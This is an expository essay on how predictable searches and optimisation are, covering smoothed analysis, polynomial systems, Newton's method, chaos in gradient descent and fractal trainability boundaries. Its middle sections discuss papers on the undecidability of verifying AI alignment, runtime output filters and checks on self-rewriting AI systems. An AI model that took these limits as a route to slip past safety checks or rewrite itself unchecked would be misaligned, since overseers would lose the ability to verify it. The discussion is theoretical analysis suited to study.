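A worst-case result shows that a family of problems contains hard cases, but not how often they come up in practice. Simplex usually works well in practice, even though it takes exponentially many steps on some problems. To explain this, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng invented *smoothed analysis*, which takes any problem, makes small random changes to its numbers, and averages the running time over those changes. They proved that this average is polynomial for a version of simplex. The exponentially slow cases depend on an exact arrangement of numbers, which small random changes almost always destroy.

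Suppose, for example, that a weighted cut problem has 100 nodes with four links each, which makes 200 links. Each link's weight is chosen at random from a range 0.01 wide, which an adversary may place anywhere between 0 and 1. Whether moving a node helps depends only on which of its four neighbours are in its group, so each node has 16 possible gains or losses and the network has 1,600. The chance that any particular one is a gain smaller than ε is at most ε/0.01, so the chance that at least one of the 1,600 is such a gain is at most 160,000ε.

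With ε set to 6.25 × 10⁻⁸, there is a 1% chance that some improving move gains less than ε. In the other 99% of cases, the search must stop within 3.2 billion moves, whichever start and improving moves it uses, because each move gains at least ε and the total weight is at most 200. A computer could run that search in minutes. Predicting the end point for networks of this kind is PSPACE-complete in the worst case, but for nearly all slightly randomised networks, running the search is a practical way to find it.

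This simple argument fails when nodes have many links, because the number of possible gains doubles with every extra link. Under smoothed analysis, a search is also easy to predict only because it is short enough to run. The relevance of smoothed analysis depends on whether real problems contain this sort of noise. Measured costs and distances usually do, but it is less clear whether genomes do. An adversary who controls every digit can preserve the hard cases.

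Complexity classes can't rate the difficulty of a single case, because its answer is fixed and a program could just print it. In *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter propose measuring that difficulty by adding a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time, then taking the lowest total among programs that find the answer and prove it correct. For a lock with a million possible codes, storing the right code adds about 20 bits to the program's length, while trying every code adds about 20 to the logarithm of its running time. The measure therefore treats knowledge and search as interchangeable. However, finding the best program for a real problem may be harder than solving the problem.

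### What an arbitrary program will do

The problems so far are at worst extremely slow to solve, but some questions about programs in general cannot be answered by any method. *Rice's theorem* (1953) states that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem does not apply to properties of the code itself, such as its length.

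The proof relies on the *halting problem*, the task of telling whether a program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed that no program can always do this, because another program could run the predictor on its own code and then do the opposite of what was predicted. A checker that could always tell whether a program will ever send a forbidden message would solve the halting problem. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its messages blocked and sends the forbidden message if P finishes. Checking the new program would then tell us whether P halts, so no such checker can exist.

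Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to AI. Given a function that classifies outputs as acceptable or unacceptable, no method can decide for every possible AI system whether all its outputs will be acceptable. The theorem doesn't support the broader claim in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. A program that prints "hello" and stops is easy to predict, even if its programming language can express any computation. The theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, but developers need to check only the programs they build.

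Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building systems that always halt. If a network takes inputs of L bits and always produces an output, one could in principle check its output for all 2ᴸ inputs. This is infeasible in practice, since there are 2⁴⁰⁰ (about 10¹²⁰) possible black-and-white images of even 20 by 20 pixels. Melo and colleagues suggest a safeguard that needs less computation, which checks each output as the system runs and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The check must then run every time, the defaults may be useless, and somebody still has to define what counts as acceptable. An AI agent that calls a network in a loop might never stop, so it also needs a limit on its number of steps.

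Some questions about a program's behaviour are undecidable even if the program always halts. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program P for n steps, and misbehave only if P finishes in that time. The first program halts for every n, but deciding whether it ever misbehaves requires deciding whether P halts. The exhaustive check works because the network always halts and its inputs have a fixed size.

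Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that a guarantee for a finite system doesn't cover what the system becomes after it rewrites itself. He accepts that a fixed finite system can be checked in principle, though the check is PSPACE-hard. He then proves that no algorithm can tell, for every system that is safe now, whether its next version will also be safe. He concludes that an automatic check can give a lasting guarantee only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, and he considers such systems narrow rather than general.

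The proof covers systems that may rewrite themselves in any way. A developer could instead permit only changes that come with a proof of safety, and a computer can check such a proof without solving the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita considers this some loss of generality, because the system must forgo safe changes that it can't prove safe. We can't determine from computability theory how much useful ability the system would lose.

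## Comparison with non-linear algebraic systems

The main kind of non-linear algebraic system is the polynomial system, a list of equations built from sums and products of unknowns, such as x² + y² = 5 and xy = 2. The equations fix all the solutions at once, without the starting point and steps that a search has. In this example, the solutions are (1, 2), (2, 1), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). Solving a larger system can still be as hard as predicting where a search will stop, and mathematicians often do it by searching.

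### Counting solutions in advance

Bézout's theorem gives an upper bound on the number of isolated solutions without requiring the system to be solved. A solution is *isolated* if no other solution lies arbitrarily close to it. The bound is the product of the equations' degrees, where an equation's degree is the highest number of unknowns multiplied together in any term, counting repeats. Two quadratic equations in two unknowns have at most four isolated solutions, so the example has the maximum number. Twenty quadratics in twenty unknowns have at most 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. *A Faster Solution to Smale's 17th Problem I* (2019) gives a system that reaches the bound, in which the square of every unknown is 1, so each unknown can be 1 or −1 regardless of the others.

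The bound covers complex solutions, which may involve the square root of −1, as well as real ones. If the 5 in the example becomes a 3, there are still four solutions, but none of them is real. Subtracting twice the second equation from the first proves this, because it gives (x − y)² = −1, which is impossible for real numbers. Failing to find a real solution by search would not prove that none exists.

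A *Gröbner basis* is a rewritten version of a system that has the same solutions and is easier to solve. For the original example, one such basis is

x⁴ − 5x² + 4 = 0 and 2y = 5x − x³

The equation in x alone has the solutions 1, −1, 2 and −2, and the other equation gives the matching value of y. The method is exact but can require an enormous amount of computation. For twenty typical quadratics, the equation in a single unknown would have degree 1,048,576. In 1982, Ernst Mayr and Albert Meyer constructed systems for which the degrees in the basis grow doubly exponentially with the number of unknowns.

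*Homotopy continuation* starts with an easier system whose solutions are known and gradually changes it into the one to be solved, following each solution as it moves. For example, x² = 2 can be solved by starting with x² = 1 and raising the right-hand side in small steps, which moves the solutions from 1 and −1 to about 1.4142 and −1.4142. Each path usually takes little work, but the basic method follows as many paths as Bézout's upper bound on the number of solutions, which is over a million for a system of twenty quadratics. Computers can follow many paths in parallel, and more refined methods start with fewer paths when a system is known to have fewer solutions.

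### Deciding whether a real solution exists

Polynomial equations can encode logical puzzles, which is one reason it is hard to tell whether they have a real solution. The equation x² = x forces x to be 0 or 1, which can stand for false and true. The equation (1 − a)(1 − b)c = 0 requires that a is true, b is true or c is false. Enough equations like this can express any problem in *NP*, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes.

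Real solutions can also be too large to write down. Suppose the first unknown is 2 and every other unknown is the square of the one before. The twentieth has more than half a million binary digits, and the fiftieth has over 560 trillion. Someone who guessed the solution could not check it quickly by writing out the numbers.

When inequalities are allowed as well as equations, complexity theorists call this decision problem the *existential theory of the reals*. The class of problems that can be translated into it, ∃ℝ, contains NP and lies within PSPACE. Researchers commonly believe ∃ℝ is larger than NP, but nobody has proved this.

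### Networks as polynomial systems

The stationary points of a polynomial objective, where its gradient is zero, are the solutions of a polynomial system. *The loss surface of deep linear networks* (2018) and *Complex Critical Points of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2023) use this fact to study networks whose neurons only multiply and add.

A case with two weights shows what the approach can reveal. One of Liang and Montúfar's objectives is ½(uv − 0.5)² + 0.1(u² + v²), which favours a product close to 0.5 and penalises large weights. Its stationary points satisfy two cubic equations:

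v(uv − 0.5) + 0.2u = 0 and u(uv − 0.5) + 0.2v = 0

Bézout's bound allows nine isolated solutions, but eliminating one unknown shows that there are only five. Two of them are not real. The others are (0, 0), which is not a minimum, and the two minima, at about (0.548, 0.548) and (−0.548, −0.548). If gradient descent settles, it does so at one of these three points, whatever its starting point and step size. Without the penalty on large weights, every pair of weights with a product of 0.5 would be a solution. Those solutions form a curve, so they aren't isolated and Bézout's bound doesn't apply to them.

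Training a network exactly means deciding whether any weights bring the total error below a given threshold. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) proved that this is as hard as the existential theory of the reals. The result holds even for networks with two layers of neurons that only add their weighted inputs, but it relied on specially chosen connections. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) removed this restriction for networks that use the ReLU function, and showed that the problem is hard even with two inputs and two outputs. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such results, notes that the problem might not be decidable with some other activation functions.

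These theorems concern exact answers and worst-case training data. If training brings a network's error down to the required threshold, the developer knows that suitable weights exist in that case. The theorems matter more when training ends above the threshold, because there is probably no fast general method for telling whether better weights exist.

Abrahamsen and colleagues also suggest that their result helps to explain why neural networks can solve problems that methods based on discrete choices fail to solve. This is speculative, because the difficulty of finding the best weights does not show that the weights found in practice use whatever causes that difficulty.

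### Newton's method and its tangled basins

Many equation solvers improve an estimate repeatedly, as gradient descent does. Newton's method follows the tangent to the graph of a polynomial p until it reaches zero:

new x = x − p(x) ÷ (slope of p at x)

Starting from 1, Newton's method gave estimates of 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142 for the positive root of x² − 2. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 took 13 steps to settle at 1.4142.

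With two roots, Newton's method goes to the one closer to the start, but with three the pattern is much more complicated. The polynomial x³ − x has roots at −1, 0 and 1, and the table shows what happens from four neighbouring starts.

| Start | Next estimates | Root reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | −0.406, 0.266 | 0 |
| 0.45 | −0.464, 0.567, −10.2 | −1 |
| 0.46 | −0.533, 2.05 | 1 |
| 0.47 | −0.616, −3.41 | −1 |

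The root that the method reaches changes infinitely often as the starting point falls towards 0.4472, from which the method alternates forever between 0.4472 and −0.4472. If the starting points can be complex numbers, the basins of the three roots have a fractal boundary, with fine detail at every magnification. Every point on the edge of one basin is also on the edge of the other two. *Connected McMullen-like Julia sets in a Chebyshev-Halley Family* (2024) explains that applying a root-finding formula of this kind to a polynomial divides the complex plane into a tame part and a chaotic part.

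Newton's method can fail from a whole range of starting points. When applied to x³ − 2x + 2, the method goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, and iterations that start close to 0 converge to the same cycle. The polynomial has a real root at about −1.769, but the method never reaches it from these starting points.

In 1987, Curtis McMullen proved that no formula of this general kind avoids such failures for all polynomials. *Computing Spectra* (2015) sets out the result. A *purely iterative* method turns a polynomial into one rational formula and applies it repeatedly. The method is reliable if it reaches a root from almost every start for almost every polynomial. Newton's method is reliable only for quadratics, but it becomes reliable for cubics when applied to a different function with the same roots. In the failed example, dividing the polynomial by 3x² − 9x + 2 gives such a function, and the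 estimates from 0 become −0.286, −0.937, −1.691 and −1.769. No purely iterative method is reliable for polynomials of degree four or more.

The theorem allows several ways round this limit:

- Some reliable methods also use complex conjugation, which reverses the sign of a number's imaginary part.
- Someone can use the output of one reliable method as input to another. According to *Some connections of complex dynamics* (2020), chains of this kind can solve polynomials up to degree five, but no further.
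- Newton's method itself can find every root if someone runs it from enough well-chosen starts. John Hubbard, Dierk Schleicher and Scott Sutherland found a set of starts that depends only on the polynomial's degree.

McMullen's theorem therefore doesn't imply that gradient descent must fail. Gradient descent on the squared size of a complex polynomial involves conjugation, so we can infer that the theorem doesn't apply to it.

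### Finding one solution quickly on average

In his 1998 list of problems for the next century, Stephen Smale asked whether an algorithm could find one approximate complex solution of n polynomial equations in n unknowns in polynomial time on average. "Approximate" here means close enough to a true solution for Newton's method to converge to it very quickly.

Each part of the question avoids a known obstacle. Just listing all the solutions could take exponential time, since twenty quadratics in twenty unknowns have 4,620 coefficients in total but up to 1,048,576 isolated solutions. It is NP-hard even to tell whether a system has finitely many solutions, but averaging over random systems avoids the worst cases.

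Carlos Beltrán and Luis Miguel Pardo found an algorithm that met Smale's target but made random choices. Bürgisser and Cucker (2009), in *On a Problem Posed by Steve Smale*, described one without random choices that was only slightly slower than polynomial time. They also showed that a randomised algorithm runs in polynomial time under Spielman and Teng's smoothed analysis. Lairez (2015), in *A deterministic algorithm to compute approximate roots of polynomial systems*, completed the solution by removing the random choices from Beltrán and Pardo's algorithm.

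These algorithms use homotopy continuation, but they follow one path instead of a million. The solution they reach depends on where the path starts. Smale considered the problem even harder for real solutions, which may not exist. *On Smale's 17th problem over the reals* (2024) gives polynomial-time algorithms for real systems, including one for systems with fewer equations than unknowns.

### The square-root search as a cubic map

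With a step size of s, each step of the square-root search is

x → (1 + 8s)x − 4sx³

The equation for the stationary points, 4x(x² − 2) = 0, has the same three solutions for every step size s, but the search's behaviour depends heavily on s.

*The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) analyses the map z → (1 + a)z − az³. Measuring x in units of √2 turns the square-root search into this map with a = 8s, so the paper's thresholds can be converted into step sizes. Except in its last row, the table describes almost every start from which the estimates stay bounded.

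| Step size | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1036 | Settles at a root, and the objective falls at every step |
| 0.1036 to 0.125 | Settles at a root, but the objective can rise on the way |
| 0.125 to 0.1545 | Alternates between two values |
| 0.1545 to 0.1628 | Cycles through 4 values, then 8, then 16 and so on |
| 0.1628 to 0.25 | Chaotic, with some ranges of regular cycles |
| Above 0.25 | Diverges from almost every start |

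At a step size of 0.15, the search alternates between 1.034 and 1.612. At 0.158, it cycles through 1.095, 1.649, 0.899 and 1.576. Each time the cycle length doubles, the new cycle lasts over a smaller range of step sizes. The ratio between successive ranges approaches about 4.67, the Feigenbaum constant, which also appears in many unrelated systems. Chaotic estimates stay on one side of zero until the step size reaches about 0.1998, after which they can move between positive and negative values. At 0.26, a search that starts at 1 goes to 2.04, −2.55 and 9.32, then diverges.

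Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *From Stability to Chaos*, had already proved much of this for an equivalent map, including divergence from almost every starting point above the last threshold. They showed that this map also describes the training of a two-layer network with squared activations when the training examples are at right angles. In simulations, the same phases appeared without that condition. They also found that averaging a model's predictions over the course of training made its test error more stable, even when training never settled.

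The cycles are solutions of polynomial equations too. A value that returns to itself after two steps satisfies an equation of degree nine. At a step size of 0.15, the nine solutions are 0, ±1.414, ±2.309, ±1.034 and ±1.612. At 0.1, the last four are complex, so a search over real numbers cannot reach them. They meet at √2 and −√2 when the step size reaches 0.125, and above that they are real. Alternation therefore begins at the step size where these solutions become real, which is the edge of stability for this search. This follows from Hofmann's formula for the two alternating values. Long cycles are still hard to find this way, because the degree of the equation triples with every step.

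When the step size is exactly 0.25, there is a formula for the entire chaotic path. If the starting value is 2 cos θ, then the value after t steps is

(−1)ᵗ × 2 cos(3ᵗθ)

Someone who knows θ exactly can calculate the millionth estimate without calculating the ones before it, so this chaotic process is not computationally irreducible in Wolfram's sense. But any error in θ triples at every step, so an error of one ten-billionth grows to about 1 after 21 steps. Long-run averages are much easier to predict. For almost every starting value, the estimate is above 1 or below −1 two thirds of the time.

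Hofmann extends the analysis to chains of many equal weights multiplied together. Longer chains need smaller steps, but the thresholds hardly change once he adjusts for length. After this adjustment, the edge of stability stays at 1. Alternation between two values ends at 1.236 for the shortest chain and 1.252 in the limit of very long ones, and the doublings end at 1.302 and 1.327 respectively.

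A real network can become unstable in many directions, so its behaviour need not follow a single-variable table. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, trained a small transformer at the edge of stability. Its curvature was 5% to 14% above the threshold in several directions, but exactly at the threshold along the steps training took.

### Fractal boundaries in training

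Newton's method has a fractal boundary between starting points that lead to different roots. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) looked for a similar boundary between training settings that succeed and those that make the loss grow without limit. He trained a network with 272 weights many times from the same starting point, each time with a different pair of step sizes for its two layers. He then mapped the pairs, coloured by outcome. As he zoomed in on the boundary, doubling the magnification about 50 times, new detail kept appearing over more than ten orders of magnitude.

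The pattern appeared in all six versions of the experiment, including one that used a random batch of data at each step, which Sohl-Dickstein had expected to blur the detail. But he picked by hand which parts of the boundary to enlarge, and he points out that some parts can't be fractal. For example, if the step size for the input layer is tiny, training amounts to linear regression, which has a known formula.

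Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, found that gradient descent on x² + 0.2 cos(20πx) has a fractal boundary between step sizes at which it diverges and those at which it doesn't, so such a boundary doesn't require a neural network. When Liu varied the height and width of the ripples that the cosine term adds, fractal boundaries appeared at about the point where the objective stopped being convex.

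Non-convexity is not always enough, though. The square-root objective isn't convex, but the search begins to diverge at a step size of 0.25 for almost every start between −2 and 2. Any exceptions are too rare for a grid of experiments to find.

Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, repeated Sohl-Dickstein's experiment on a transformer with about 96,000 parameters, trained to predict characters in Shakespeare. The *fractal dimension* of a boundary measures how intricate it is, from 1 for a smooth curve to 2 for one so tangled that it fills an area. Torkamandi measured about 1.97 at several magnifications, and 1.54 to 1.82 in other regions. Random speckle would also give a dimension close to 2. Torkamandi classified runs using fixed cut-offs for the loss and its variance, so some of the fine structure could come from runs close to a cut-off rather than from a boundary between success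 and divergence.

Liang and Montúfar have the strongest theoretical result. For the two-weight objective that penalises large weights, the boundary between starting points that converge and those that diverge is fractal. After allowing for symmetry, it consists of three smaller, distorted copies of itself. When gradient descent converges to a minimum, it always reaches either the closest or the farthest, and near some points on the boundary, both outcomes occur in every region, however small. Small enough steps remove this uncertainty. From u = 1 and v = 0.5, for example, their theorem guarantees convergence to the closest minimum for almost any step size below about 1.2.

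A simpler solution set does not necessarily make a search easier to predict. The penalty replaces an infinite curve of minima with two easily calculated points, but it also changes the boundary of convergence from essentially smooth to fractal.

### How much precision helps

Measuring the starting point more precisely improves forecasts less near a fractal boundary than near a smooth one. For a boundary of dimension D on a two-dimensional map, the share of starting points whose outcome could change if they moved by a distance ε is roughly proportional to ε^(2 − D). Halving that share takes twice the precision for a smooth boundary (D = 1) and about 2.5 times the precision for Liang and Montúfar's boundary, which has an estimated dimension of 1.249.

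Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, argue that training can be far less predictable than this. In a *riddled* basin, every start that leads to one outcome has starts arbitrarily close to it that lead to another, so even a tiny error in the start can change the outcome. They trained a network with four weights on eight data points, using a large step size of 2.7. Its two hidden neurons usually became either identical or exact opposites. The share of starts whose outcome was uncertain was proportional to ε^0.08, where ε is the error in the start, so halving that share took about 5,800 times the precision.

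Ly and Gong then trained about 500,000 larger networks. In one image classifier, they recorded which neurons in the last hidden layer stopped contributing. Reducing the difference between two starting points across ten powers of ten did not noticeably reduce the chance that different neurons would stop contributing. This was also true on hardware that repeats its arithmetic exactly, which rules out random rounding errors as the cause. Networks with different inactive neurons can still compute similar functions, but they report that the differences between the learned functions also hardly depended on the size of the initial difference.

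They describe these results as consistent with riddled basins, the strongest claim that experiments of finite precision can support. The results concern which solution training reaches, so a forecast of overall accuracy could still be reliable.

### Solution sets and single runs

A search with a fixed number of steps can be written as a polynomial system if each step uses only sums and products. Ten steps of the square-root search become ten cubic equations, each giving the next estimate in terms of the last. For a given starting value, Bézout's bound allows up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, solutions, but there is exactly one. The obvious way to find it is to solve the equations in order, which means running the search. Since equations like x² = x can represent the bits in a computer, the same is true of any program that runs for a limited time.

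Searches and polynomial systems therefore seem to differ less in what they can describe than in what people usually ask about them. People often want to know about all the solutions of a polynomial system, such as how many there are or whether one exists, but with a search they want to know which solution it will reach. Both kinds of question can be hard to answer even when the system or search has a very short description. A polynomial system can have too many solutions to list, while the result of a search can depend on tiny details of its starting point even when only two results are possible.

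A search can also return an answer when the equations have no solution. The system x² + y² = 3 and xy = 2 has no real solution, but a search can still minimise the sum of the squared errors in the two equations. The lowest possible sum is 0.2, where x and y are both about 1.265 or both about −1.265. This answer may be a useful compromise, but someone who saw only the remaining error could not tell whether the equations had no solution or the search had stopped at a poor local minimum. Algebra shows that there is no real solution, because the two equations together imply (x − y)² = −1.

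The comparison is least helpful for systems that model their surroundings. If one equation in a polynomial system changes, the old solutions may disappear, and someone has to solve the system again. Gradient descent follows the slope of whatever objective it has and doesn't plan a way round an obstacle. By contrast, the robot in *The ground of optimization* can lift a ball over a new barrier in its valley, so in effect it solves the new problem itself.

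In principle, one could write equations for the valley, the barrier and every bit of the robot's program over a limited time. Solving them would give the ball's final position for one barrier. The prediction that the ball will reach the bottom applies to many barriers, but it relies on evidence about the robot's goal and abilities, which counting the equations' solutions does not provide.
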